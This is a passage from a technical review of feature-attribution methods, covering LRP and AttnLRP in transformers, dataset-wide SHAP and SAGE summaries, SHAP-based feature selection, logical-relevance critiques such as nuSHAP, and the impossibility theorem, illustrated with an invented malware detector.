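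Negative shares can prevent this convergence. Neither the basic rule nor DeepLIFT converged, and *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification (2021)* found that randomising the weights changed DeepLIFT's explanations. However, αβ with the common setting α = 2, β = 1 did converge. Mixing the rules helped only partly. When VGG-16 used the basic rule in its fully connected layers and αβ in its convolutional layers, randomising the weights changed which regions were bright but not the details within them. The mixture did not solve the problem in ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer.

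Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test is a poor way to rank methods. Five of the six had also helped to introduce LRP. Their first objection is that the similarity measure rewards noise. Two unrelated random pictures have almost no similarity, so a method that produced noise would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may explain why gradient methods do well.

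Their second objection is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, the patch cannot affect the output whatever the top layers do, and a correct explanation will give it no relevance before or after randomisation. Strongly active neurons also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues' formula implies that if one group of neurons is ten times as active as another of the same size and its randomly weighted sum is positive, the weaker group's sum matches or exceeds it only about 3 per cent of the time. In ResNet-34, connections that skip a layer carried much of the signal past the randomised weights, so the class scores themselves stayed similar.

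Binder and colleagues also blurred the 30 patches that each method rated highest in each of 1,000 photographs, and measured how far the classifier's output fell. Several versions of LRP did much better than gradient methods, although they had done worse in the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation must respond to the weights, but argue that the randomisation test should only be pass or fail.

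Their objections are convincing reasons not to use the similarity score as a ranking, but they do not explain the cat and the spaniel, because that comparison involved no random weights. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective (2025)* interprets these attributions as representing the input information that the network used, not as scores for each input. If so, they could still show which parts of the input a network uses, but an analyst could not treat them as shares of the malicious score.

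According to Sixt and colleagues, the averaging is a greater risk in fully connected layers than in convolutional ones. Many malware detectors that use tables of features consist entirely of fully connected layers. If a detector has separate benign and malicious outputs, an analyst can check for the problem by explaining both outputs for the same file. If the file contains evidence for both classes, nearly proportional attributions suggest that the rule is not distinguishing between them.

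### Transformers

The rules above assume that a neuron adds up inputs with fixed weights. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also multiply together quantities that each depend on the input. In their attention layers, each token (a word or part of one) receives a weighted average of vectors, called values, from other tokens. The layer computes the weights by comparing the tokens with one another and applying softmax, which turns the results into positive numbers that add up to 1.

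Researchers have proposed two main ways to pass relevance through the product of attention weights and values. CP-LRP, published in 2022, treats the weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP, published in 2024, gives half to the weights and half to the values, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax by multiplying the softmax's gradient by its input.

Arras and colleagues compared the two on English sentences in which a language model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The verb's subject should get the most relevance, so they measured the average of 1 divided by its rank, which is 1 if the subject always comes first:

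| Model | AttnLRP | CP-LRP | Gradient | Random attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base version | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2, small version | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

AttnLRP did far better than the other methods on Llama, but CP-LRP did better on GPT-2, and the size of the gradient alone did as well as AttnLRP on BERT. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changed between models. The test also assumes that a model that picks the right verb uses the subject to do so.

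*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, October 2025) compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP with the effect of leaving out one token at a time. The tests used BERT models trained to judge whether a text was positive or negative. On SST, a set of short texts, the average correlation with the leave-one-out effect was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. On IMDB, which has longer reviews, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.26. Applying CP-LRP's treatment only to some middle and later layers produced most of the improvement over AttnLRP, which suggests that AttnLRP's softmax step causes errors in those layers.

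You and colleagues also show that AttnLRP's equal split depends on the order of multiplication. For the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24, multiplying the first two numbers first gives attributions of 6, 6 and 12, while starting with the last two gives 12, 6 and 6. Setting any of the three numbers to zero makes the product zero, and the Shapley value with a zero reference gives each number 8. In two small networks that computed the same function in different orders, AttnLRP's attributions had a correlation of only 0.79.

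Leaving out one token, like removing one feature, gives little credit to words that can stand in for each other, and a long review may contain many of them. When You and colleagues deleted tokens in order of relevance, AttnLRP's ranking lowered the score more than CP-LRP's on the short texts, but less on the long reviews. The experiments therefore support using CP-LRP to predict the effect of removing a single token, but do not show that it is better in general.

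In tests on image transformers by Nishankar and colleagues, AttnLRP's softmax rule kept only 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 for CP-LRP, although it located objects better in one standard model. They also found that an unsuitable rule for normalisation layers can reduce the total relevance to exactly zero. These layers rescale their inputs to a standard size, so multiplying all the inputs by the same number leaves the output unchanged, and the products of gradient and input must therefore add up to zero. The usual remedy is to treat the scaling factor as a constant. A relevance map can look sensible even when its total is zero, so the total at each layer is worth checking.

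### Backward rules as games

LRP's rules were originally chosen because they seemed reasonable, not derived from axioms. *Playing the Network Backward (2026)* derives some of them from game theory. Its game has two opposing players, whereas the players in SHAP's game are the features. The two players move backward through the network from the output, choosing at each neuron whether to stop and where to go next. The same player continues after a move along a positive weight, but the turn passes to the opponent if the weight is negative. A feature's attribution depends on the difference between how often play reaches it on one player's turn and how often it does on the other's.

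The paper proves that, in ReLU networks, best play in one version of the game gives the gradient. In a second version, players spread their moves in proportion to each input's contribution, which gives the αβ rule. The proof does not determine a unique rule, in the way the Shapley axioms determine a unique division of credit, because α and β are settings of the game. The paper acknowledges that other games are possible.

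Changing the game produces new propagation rules. With settings that made players favour the strongest routes and avoid uncertain ones, the method scored 0.711 for placing relevance on the labelled object, compared with 0.644 for the best existing methods. This test used 565 photographs and the image transformer ViT-B/16. But the method was worse than AttnLRP at identifying the pixels that the prediction depended on. When the researchers altered the highest-ranked pixels first, the measure of the remaining score was 7.48, compared with 6.43 for AttnLRP (lower is better).

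The paper also applies the randomisation test to the routes through the network. Randomising the last layer was enough to change the distribution of routes, even where the attributions stayed similar. With every layer of ViT-B/16 randomised, the αβ attributions still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the originals, the highest of all the methods tested. The calculation responds to the weights, but much of that response is lost when it is reduced to one number per feature, which is all an analyst sees.

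## Summarising attributions over a whole dataset

An analyst can find out what a detector relies on in general, not just why it flagged one file, by explaining its prediction for every file in a dataset and combining the results. SHAP is the usual choice, although an analyst can average the attributions from any local method in the same way.

### Averages and plots

The four kinds of background file used earlier have these interventional SHAP values:

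| File | Score | x₁ packed | x₂ start-up key | x₃ signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0,0,1) | −1 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (1,1,0) | 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1,1,1) | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Signed mean | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Packing raises the scores of half the files by 1 and lowers those of the other half by 1, so its mean signed attribution is zero even though it matters most. With any detector, every feature's signed mean is zero if the explained files are also the background data, because explaining file A against file B gives the opposite attributions to explaining B against A, and these cancel over all pairs. Analysts therefore average the absolute values.

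The mean absolute SHAP value combines how large a feature's effect is with how often it occurs. Suppose one feature adds 10 points to the score of one file in a hundred, and another adds 0.4 points to half of all files. Both have a mean absolute SHAP value of about 0.2, but only the rare feature can determine a file's classification by itself. The average also discards the direction of the effect. According to *φ-Table* (2025), most global SHAP reports still rank features by size without showing direction, uncertainty or stability.

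Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, proposed plots that keep more of this information. A beeswarm plot has one row per feature and one dot per file. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, its colour is the feature's value, and dots pile up where many files have similar SHAP values. In a model of death risk for 14,407 people, the plot had long tails to the right for many medical measurements, which had little importance on average but greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people.

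A dependence plot shows one feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Vertical spread among points with the same feature value suggests interactions with other features. In the death-risk model, a blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk most in younger people.

The spread appears only if the interacting features vary separately. If packing and start-up keys occurred independently, each in half the files, packing would have a SHAP value of 1.25 in packed files with a key and 0.75 in packed files without one. In the table above, packing's SHAP value is 1.0 in every packed file, so a dependence plot would not show the detector's interaction.

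### Measures that are global from the start

Mean absolute SHAP needs no labels, as *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) points out, so it cannot show whether a feature makes predictions more accurate or only changes them. Permutation importance uses labels to measure how much performance drops when one feature's values are shuffled among the files and the model is run again without retraining. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) reports both measures for its models and repeats each shuffle 30 times to estimate the uncertainty.

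Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) importance retrains the model without a feature and measures the loss in performance. Partial dependence sets the feature to a chosen value in every file and averages the model's output. Repeating this for different values gives a curve of the average score against the feature's value. The curve can be flat when the feature raises some scores and lowers others, because these effects can cancel in the average.

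Two further measures apply the Shapley formula to the whole dataset. Shapley effects divide up the variance of the outcome Y that the features explain. The value of a coalition S, as *Regional Explanations* defines it, is

v(S) = Var(E[Y given X_S]) / Var(Y).

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) introduced SAGE (Shapley Additive Global Importance) in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. SAGE divides the reduction in a model's prediction error, or loss, among its features. The value of a coalition of features S is the loss from always predicting the average minus the loss when the model is given only the features in S. SAGE values equal the average of SHAP values calculated for the loss on each example, but the paper's algorithm estimates them directly, with 100 to 10,000 times fewer model evaluations.

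Suppose that the packed files in the example are malicious and the others are benign. The detector then classifies every file correctly, and the measures give these results:

| Measure | x₁ packed | x₂ start-up key | x₃ signed | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | How far the feature moves the score |
| Partial dependence, change from 0 to 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | How the average score changes if every file has the feature |
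| Permutation importance, points of accuracy | 37.5 | 12.5 | 0 | How much this detector's accuracy depends on the feature |
| LOCO, points of accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 | How much accuracy a retrained detector would lose |
| Shapley effects | 50% | 50% | 0% | The feature's share of the explained variation in the labels |
| SAGE, interventional, squared error of the verdict | 77% | 27% | −4% | The feature's share of this detector's reduction in error |

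The signature changes the score as much as the start-up key does, but shuffling the signature never changes a verdict. LOCO gives packing and the key zero because each can replace the other after retraining. The Shapley effects split the credit equally between packing and the key because both carry the same information about the labels. SAGE's practical algorithm fills in missing features as interventional SHAP does, so its result also depends on the detector's output for files that do not exist. The signature's share is negative because it leads to mistakes on some of those files.

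Covert and colleagues tested whether the sum of importance scores for a subset of features predicts the performance of a model retrained on that subset. SAGE did only slightly better than permutation importance, a simpler method, with correlations of 0.994 and 0.992 on bank marketing data and 0.487 and 0.486 on handwritten digits. LOCO's correlation on the digits was −0.45, because removing one pixel hardly affects a retrained model.

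Permutation importance has a similar weakness with correlated features. *Boosted decision trees* (2022) notes that if a model uses two such features and only one is shuffled at a time, the other still supplies much of the information, so both seem less important than they are. Shuffling them together avoids this.

Libraries for decision trees also report gain or impurity importance, which adds up how much each feature's splits reduced the error during training. It takes almost no extra computation, but *Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) advises against it because it overrates continuous features and underrates features near the root. Suppose a file is malicious only if it has both of two independent features, each present in half the files. Whichever feature the tree tests first gets a third of the gain and the other gets two-thirds, although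 their roles are identical.

Attributions for the loss can also reveal faulty data. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model to predict how long hospital procedures would take, then swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the later data. The model's overall error did not reveal the swap, but a plot of one room's contribution to the error over time showed when it began. Similar plots uncovered a real, temporary fault in the hospital's records. A security team could monitor a detector this way, but only after learning the true labels of recent files.

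### Picking representative explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues took a different approach to global explanation. Their method, SP-LIME (submodular pick), selects a small set of single explanations for a person to read. It starts with a table W that has one row per file and one column per feature, where Wᵢⱼ is the absolute LIME weight of feature j for file i. The importance of feature j is

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ).

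The coverage of a set of files is the total importance of all features with a non-zero weight in at least one of their explanations. SP-LIME repeatedly adds the file that increases coverage most, until it reaches the number of explanations the person is willing to read. If the first explanation lists packing and the start-up key, another with the same two features adds no coverage, so SP-LIME picks a file whose explanation lists the signature instead. The resulting coverage is always at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible.

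Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to choose between two classifiers of posts about religion. Participants chose the better one much more often when SP-LIME picked the posts they saw than when the posts were random. In the word-deletion experiment, participants removed an average of 200 words with SP-LIME and 157 with random posts, and the classifiers produced with SP-LIME were more accurate on the web pages.

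SP-LIME's measure of coverage ignores whether a feature raises or lowers a score, so once one selected explanation shows a feature raising a score, another that shows it lowering a score adds no coverage for that feature. SP-LIME also needs explanations that contain few features. Most SHAP values are not exactly zero, so a single SHAP explanation could cover nearly every feature.

Another option is to group examples by their attributions and inspect each group. Lundberg and colleagues did this to find people who had a similar risk of death for similar reasons. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* describes three packages that compute, analyse and display attributions for neural networks across a dataset, partly to find spurious behaviour.

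### Selecting features by SHAP

Many people use mean absolute SHAP values to decide which features to keep. *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (2026), for example, selects features for which these values are high, but also drops any whose gain is below 10 per cent of the top feature's. Selecting features by SHAP can discard one that the model needs or keep one that adds nothing.

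Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) prove in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that a feature can have an interventional SHAP value of zero for every real input even though the model depends on it. The feature x₁ has this property in the following example. Let x₁ be a file's reputation, which is 1 for bad, −1 for good and 0 for unknown. Let x₂ be 1 if the file is new and 0 otherwise. New files always have an unknown reputation. Half the files are new, and the rest are equally likely to have a good or bad reputation. The detector's score is x₁(1 − 4x₂).

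For every real file, this score equals the reputation, x₁. Yet for a known file with a bad reputation, adding x₁ first changes the average score from 0 to −1, and adding it second changes the score from 0 to 1. These contributions cancel, so x₁ receives zero and x₂ receives the entire attribution. The change of −1 comes from giving new files a bad reputation, which never happens in practice. Partial dependence is also misleading, because it shows a bad reputation lowering the score.

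To fix this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling every column of the data separately before computing and averaging the SHAP values. In the example, this raises the reputation's mean absolute value from 0 to 0.5. They also prove a guarantee for models whose output lies between 0 and 1. If a feature's mean absolute value on the shuffled data is at most ε, some function that ignores the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below d²ε, where d is the number of features. With the 2,568 features of EMBER2024, guaranteeing an error below 0.01 would require an ε of about 1.5 billionths, so the guarantee is of little use for a detector of that size. They themselves say that better methods exist for eliminating features.

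The opposite mistake is to keep redundant features. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, consider a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y, in which each variable equals the previous one plus independent noise. X₁ and each noise term have a variance of 1, so Y has a variance of 4, of which the features can explain 3. The table shows how much explained variance each feature adds in each order of arrival:

| Order | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
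|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, X₃, X₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X₂, X₁, X₃ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₂, X₃, X₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₃, X₁, X₂ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X₃, X₂, X₁ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 1/3 | 5/6 | 11/6 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 |

X₁ and X₂ together get 39 per cent of the credit, although neither adds anything once X₃ is known. The averages correctly measure how informative the features are across all orders, but someone choosing features needs to know what each adds to the others. This example is a stronger objection to Shapley effects and conditional SAGE than to interventional SHAP. A perfect model of the chain would use only X₃, so interventional SHAP would give X₁ and X₂ zero, as it does for any proxy feature.

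Zheng and Raskutti replace the average with the minimum, which correctly selects only X₃. This works if a feature that adds nothing to one set of features also adds nothing to any larger set. That condition fails when, for example, one sensor records a signal plus interference and another records only the interference. The second sensor is valuable alongside the first but useless alone, so its minimum is zero and the method would discard it.

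LOCO also selects only X₃ in the chain, and it would keep the interference sensor. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) considers two methods suitable for finding features that add information to the rest: LOCO and a version of permutation importance that draws replacement values given the other features. The guide finds ordinary permutation importance less suitable because it relies on features being independent. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* disagrees, arguing that the best possible model ignores redundant features, so shuffling them doesn't worsen its predictions. But real models only approximate the best one, and the paper acknowledges that permutation importance has no fully valid significance test.

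A model's errors carry over into measures of feature importance across a dataset. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) shows that these errors can account for most of the error in LOCO and SAGE estimates. It recommends combining several models' predictions before measuring importance, rather than averaging the importance scores of separate models.

SHAP rankings did poorly in a direct test of feature selection on 15 datasets. In *Enhancing interpretability of rule-based classifiers through feature graphs* (2025), the top five features by permutation importance gave the highest accuracy on eight datasets, while SHAP's top five never did. With ten features, permutation importance came first on seven datasets and SHAP on two. The test gives no reason to prefer SHAP for feature selection, although these counts don't show how far behind SHAP was, and permutation rankings were less stable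 when the data were split differently.

### Choosing a method by purpose

The right measure depends on what the analyst will do with the result:

| Purpose | Method |
|---|---|
| See which features move the detector's scores, and in which direction | Beeswarm and dependence plots of SHAP values |
| Find out which features this detector needs in order to be accurate | Permutation importance on labeled files not used in training, with correlated features shuffled together |
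| Divide the detector's performance among its features | SAGE, with a statement of how it fills in missing features |
| Learn how information about the outcome is spread across features, whatever the model | Shapley effects |
| Find a feature whose data have become faulty | SHAP values for the loss, plotted over time |
| Read a few explanations that cover the detector's main features | SP-LIME |
| Remove features | Retraining without them, one feature or correlated group at a time, and comparing accuracy on new files |

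## Testing whether an attribution reflects the model

Exact SHAP values can mislead even when the features are independent and every input in the calculation is realistic. In examples from the computer scientist Joao Marques-Silva and his colleagues, the model is small enough that the deciding feature is obvious, yet SHAP assigns it a value of zero. They have argued since 2023 that such results make SHAP unfit for explaining important decisions.

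### Features that guarantee a prediction

The argument rests on a definition from logic. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if keeping their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if it stops being sufficient when it loses any of its members. A feature is logically relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. (Logical relevance has nothing to do with the relevance that LRP passes through a network.)

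Suppose the prediction to explain is the invented detector's verdict of "flagged" for the file (1,1,1). Packing and the start-up key together are sufficient for this verdict, because a file with both scores 2 or 3, depending on the signature. Neither is sufficient alone, since a signed file scores 0 with only packing and −1 with only the key. There is no other minimal sufficient set, so the signature is logically irrelevant to this verdict, although it decides the verdict for some other files.

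Logical relevance also matters to an attacker, because a feature is logically relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of changes that can alter the prediction. For this file, removing either the packing or the key is enough to avoid the alert.

### A zero for the deciding feature

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a regression tree (a decision tree that outputs numbers) with two yes/no features, x₁ and x₂. If x₁ is 1, the output is 1. If x₁ is 0, the output is −0.5 when x₂ is 0 and 1.5 when x₂ is 1. For the input (1,1), the value of x₁ alone guarantees the output of 1.

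All four inputs are equally likely, so the features are independent, and interventional and conditional SHAP give the same values. The average output is 0.75 and the output for this input is 1, so the two SHAP values must sum to 0.25. If x₁ is added first, the expected output rises from 0.75 to 1, and adding x₂ then changes nothing. If x₂ is added first, the expected output rises to 1.25, and adding x₁ then lowers it to 1. The SHAP value of each feature is the average of its two contributions. For x₁ these are +0.25 and −0.25, which average to zero. For x₂ they are 0 and 0.5, which average to 0.25.

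Using each of the four inputs in turn as the reference shows the same cancellation:

| Reference input | Its output | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

An analyst who looks at these rows before averaging them can see that x₁ matters. SHAP software normally reports only the average.

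The misplaced credit can be arbitrarily large. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025), treats the tree as one of a family in which the outputs for x₁ = 0 are 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α. For the input (1,1), SHAP assigns 0 to x₁ and α to x₂, although changing x₂ alone would not alter the output.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had already reported functions in which irrelevant features get credit, relevant ones get none, or an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that an irrelevant feature can have the largest absolute SHAP value. Some of the early examples treated class labels such as 0, 1, 4 and 7 as numbers, although an average of labels means little. The regression tree avoids that objection, and Létoffé and colleagues give further examples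 whose output changes smoothly. However, they constructed all of these models for the purpose, so the examples prove that the problem exists but do not measure how often it affects trained detectors.

### What the zero means

A natural reply is that SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, and its definition doesn't consider which features are sufficient for the prediction. In the tree, learning that x₁ is 1 raises the expected output when the features are revealed in one order and lowers it equally in the other, so its correct net effect is zero. Learning that x₂ is 1 raises the expected output if x₁ is unknown. The null-player axiom doesn't support the critics either, because it allows a feature that matters to receive zero.

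*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers a version of this reply, that attribution and logical relevance are different measures of importance. It rejects the reply and argues that Shapley values will mislead people, whatever they are taken to mean, when a decisive feature gets zero and a useless one gets the largest value. But someone who remembers that a Shapley value is the net shift from the average will not be misled. Many people, however, read a zero as "the model does not depend on this feature", and the tree shows that this reading is wrong.

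In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite a study in *Nature* that made this mistake. The study concluded that eligibility rules for cancer trials had no effect on the trials' measure of patient survival if their Shapley values were near zero. A near-zero value doesn't justify that conclusion by itself, because opposite effects may have cancelled.

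Other defences of SHAP are weaker. Létoffé and colleagues quote a 2025 paper by Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik that acknowledges SHAP's limitations but points to its "demonstrated effectiveness", its part in scientific discoveries and the more than 34,000 citations of the original paper. They rightly reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) discloses that the NeurIPS conference rejected it, but by the same standard, that doesn't count against the critics.

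Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two attribution methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. This is a good defence of SHAP as a definition, but it does not help an analyst who needs to answer a specific question, such as whether the alert would disappear without the start-up key.

### nuSHAP

Létoffé and colleagues propose applying Shapley's formula to a different game. In their method, nuSHAP, a coalition scores 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. A feature therefore gets credit only in the orders where adding it makes the coalition sufficient. In the regression tree, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. In general, a feature gets zero if and only if it is logically irrelevant.

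For the file (1,1,1), with all eight possible files equally common, SHAP and nuSHAP give these results:

| Method and output explained | x₁ packed | x₂ start-up key | x₃ signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, log-odds score | 1.25 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| SHAP, verdict | 0.42 | 0.29 | −0.08 |
| nuSHAP, verdict | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| nuSHAP, exact score | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

nuSHAP matches what an attacker would need to change for the verdict, but it is much less useful for the score. All three features are needed to guarantee a score of exactly 2, so nuSHAP gives the signature the same value as packing, even though the signature lowers the score. nuSHAP values are never negative, so they cannot show evidence that a file is harmless. They also depend on a tolerance that the user chooses. If scores within 1 point of each other count as the same, the signature's value falls from 0.33 to 0.

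In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, the same researchers (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) acknowledge another weakness: nuSHAP's game treats all insufficient coalitions alike, even if one rules out far more ways of changing the prediction than another. In their three-feature example, any two features are sufficient, so nuSHAP gives each a third of the credit. Their alternative, AxFi, counts the inputs that change the prediction without changing more features than necessary, and gives a coalition credit for the ones it rules out. The example has seven such inputs, and the features receive 36, 21 and 43 per cent of the credit. These counts depend on how many values each feature can take, and the feature with the smallest share has two possible values, while the others have three.

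Checking every possible input takes too long for complex models, so nuSHAP checks sufficiency on a sample. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* acknowledges that the results are accurate for the data but may not be for the model. Suppose the sample consists of the four kinds of background file in which packing and start-up keys always occur together, and the detector is 3x₂ − x₃, which ignores packing. Every packed file in the sample triggers an alert, so packing counts as sufficient. nuSHAP then divides the credit equally between the key and packing, which is only a proxy for it, even though the method was designed to give irrelevant features no credit.

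Unusual values cause another problem. If no other file in the sample has the same entropy as the file being explained, entropy alone counts as sufficient, even if the detector ignores it. Treating similar values as equal reduces the problem, but the user must decide how similar they have to be.

### Checking the ranking comparison

Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP on ten tabular datasets and the MNIST handwritten digits, using five types of model. They explained 50 inputs from each tabular dataset and 20 digits, and gave nuSHAP the same samples that SHAP had drawn. They measured similarity by rank-biased overlap, which compares the methods' top-one lists, then their top-two lists, and so on up to the top five, giving each comparison half the weight of the previous one. They concluded that there was "essentially no correlation" between the results.

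Their own figures do not support this. With these settings, identical rankings score about 0.97, or 0.94 when there are only four features. The last column below gives the score that two random rankings would get on average, assuming no ties:

| Dataset | Features | Average overlap | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| mux6 | 6 | 0.69–0.70 | 0.30 |
| corral | 6 | 0.50–0.53 | 0.30 |
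| adult | 14 | 0.31–0.37 | 0.13 |
| connect4 | 42 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.04 |
| spectf | 44 | 0.19–0.20 | 0.04 |
| spambase | 57 | 0.41–0.42 | 0.03 |
| coil2000 | 85 | 0.05–0.08 | 0.02 |
| clean1 | 166 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.01 |
| dna | 180 | 0.17–0.43 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The results are ranges because the researchers ranked SHAP values both with and without their signs. The overlap was above the random level for all ten tables, and close to the maximum for some individual inputs. Only the MNIST result fits the description "essentially no correlation". The rankings differ a great deal for most of the larger tables, as expected from two methods that measure different things. The comparison cannot show that SHAP's rankings are the wrong ones, because it uses nuSHAP as the standard.

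### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether someone can use an attribution to predict how the model's output would change if one input feature changed. Their theorem covers every method that satisfies efficiency and, when the model only adds up separate effects of its features, bases each feature's attribution on that feature's effect alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

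Suppose a detector uses one number, the share of a file that is compressed, which runs from 0 to 1. Half the background files have a value of 0 and half have a value of 1, and the file to be explained has 0.5. With a single feature, the SHAP value is the file's score minus the average background score. The table defines three detectors, whose scores follow straight lines between the points shown:

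| Detector | Score at 0 | At 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 | At 1 | SHAP value at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 |

SHAP gives A and B the same value, even though A's score rises with compression near the file and B's falls. It also gives different values to A and C, which behave identically near the file. DeepLIFT, averaged over the same references, gives the same numbers as SHAP because the only feature must receive the whole difference in score. The sign of the gradient distinguishes A from B.

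The theorem generalises this example to any numerical feature, provided that some background values lie outside the neighbourhood of interest and the class of possible models is flexible enough to include functions like these. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough. Under these conditions, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model in the class has both.

An analyst therefore cannot do better than guess from the attribution. Because A and B have the same attribution, any rule that reads it and answers "rising" or "falling" treats them alike. If the rule answers "rising" 70 per cent of the time, it is right about A 70 per cent of the time and about B 30 per cent of the time. The two rates cannot add up to more than 100 per cent, and someone who ignored the attribution could achieve the same. In statistical terms, the rule's specificity is at most 1 minus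 its sensitivity.

These rates are the worst case over all models in the class, so they do not imply that SHAP gives the wrong direction for half of all trained detectors. The theorem concerns what can be inferred from a single attribution. Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof that methods must disagree, but two methods could agree perfectly and both be uninformative.

Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases. For a simple family of one-feature models, axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution, they prove that the attribution's sign differs from the model's actual direction between 25 and 50 per cent of the time, given a suitable background. They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded whether the output rose or fell, and whether it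 changed much.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted these results little better than chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on others, and no method did well on images. The test concerns small changes to the input, which suits methods that examine the model near that input. SHAP might do better at explaining why an input scores higher than the background data, but many people don't use it for that.

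The theorem leaves several options open. For a linear model, attributions do reveal the direction of every effect. For a sufficiently small change, the gradient is reliable. For larger changes, an analyst can query the model directly. If the output cannot change faster than L per unit of the feature, n queries at random values within δ of the current one detect a change of ε with a probability of at least

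1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries detect the change at least 92 per cent of the time. Searching over ten features at once takes about 20,000 queries for a similar guarantee, because the query count grows exponentially with the number of features.

### When methods disagree

Many analysts use several methods, hoping to avoid the weaknesses of any one. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought attribution scores could not be compared across methods, so by disagreement they meant different top features, a different order or opposite signs.

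Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures and applied them to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods. For a neural network that classified news articles, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words usually had the same rank in two explanations. In a dataset that described criminal defendants by seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Some of the apparent agreement on that dataset would be expected by chance, because two random sets of five features out of seven share 71 per cent of their members on average.

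The methods agreed much more when they used the same features and similar procedures. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when applied to the same image patches, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) had a correlation of 0.001 for single pixels. Agreement between closely related methods is weak evidence that either is right, because they can share the same flaw.

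In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the answers, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. When Kernel SHAP was one of the two, people chose it about two-thirds of the time. A better response is to check what each method compares the input with. For example, LIME with a narrow kernel and SHAP give different attributions for the invented detector, but both are correct, because they measure different things.

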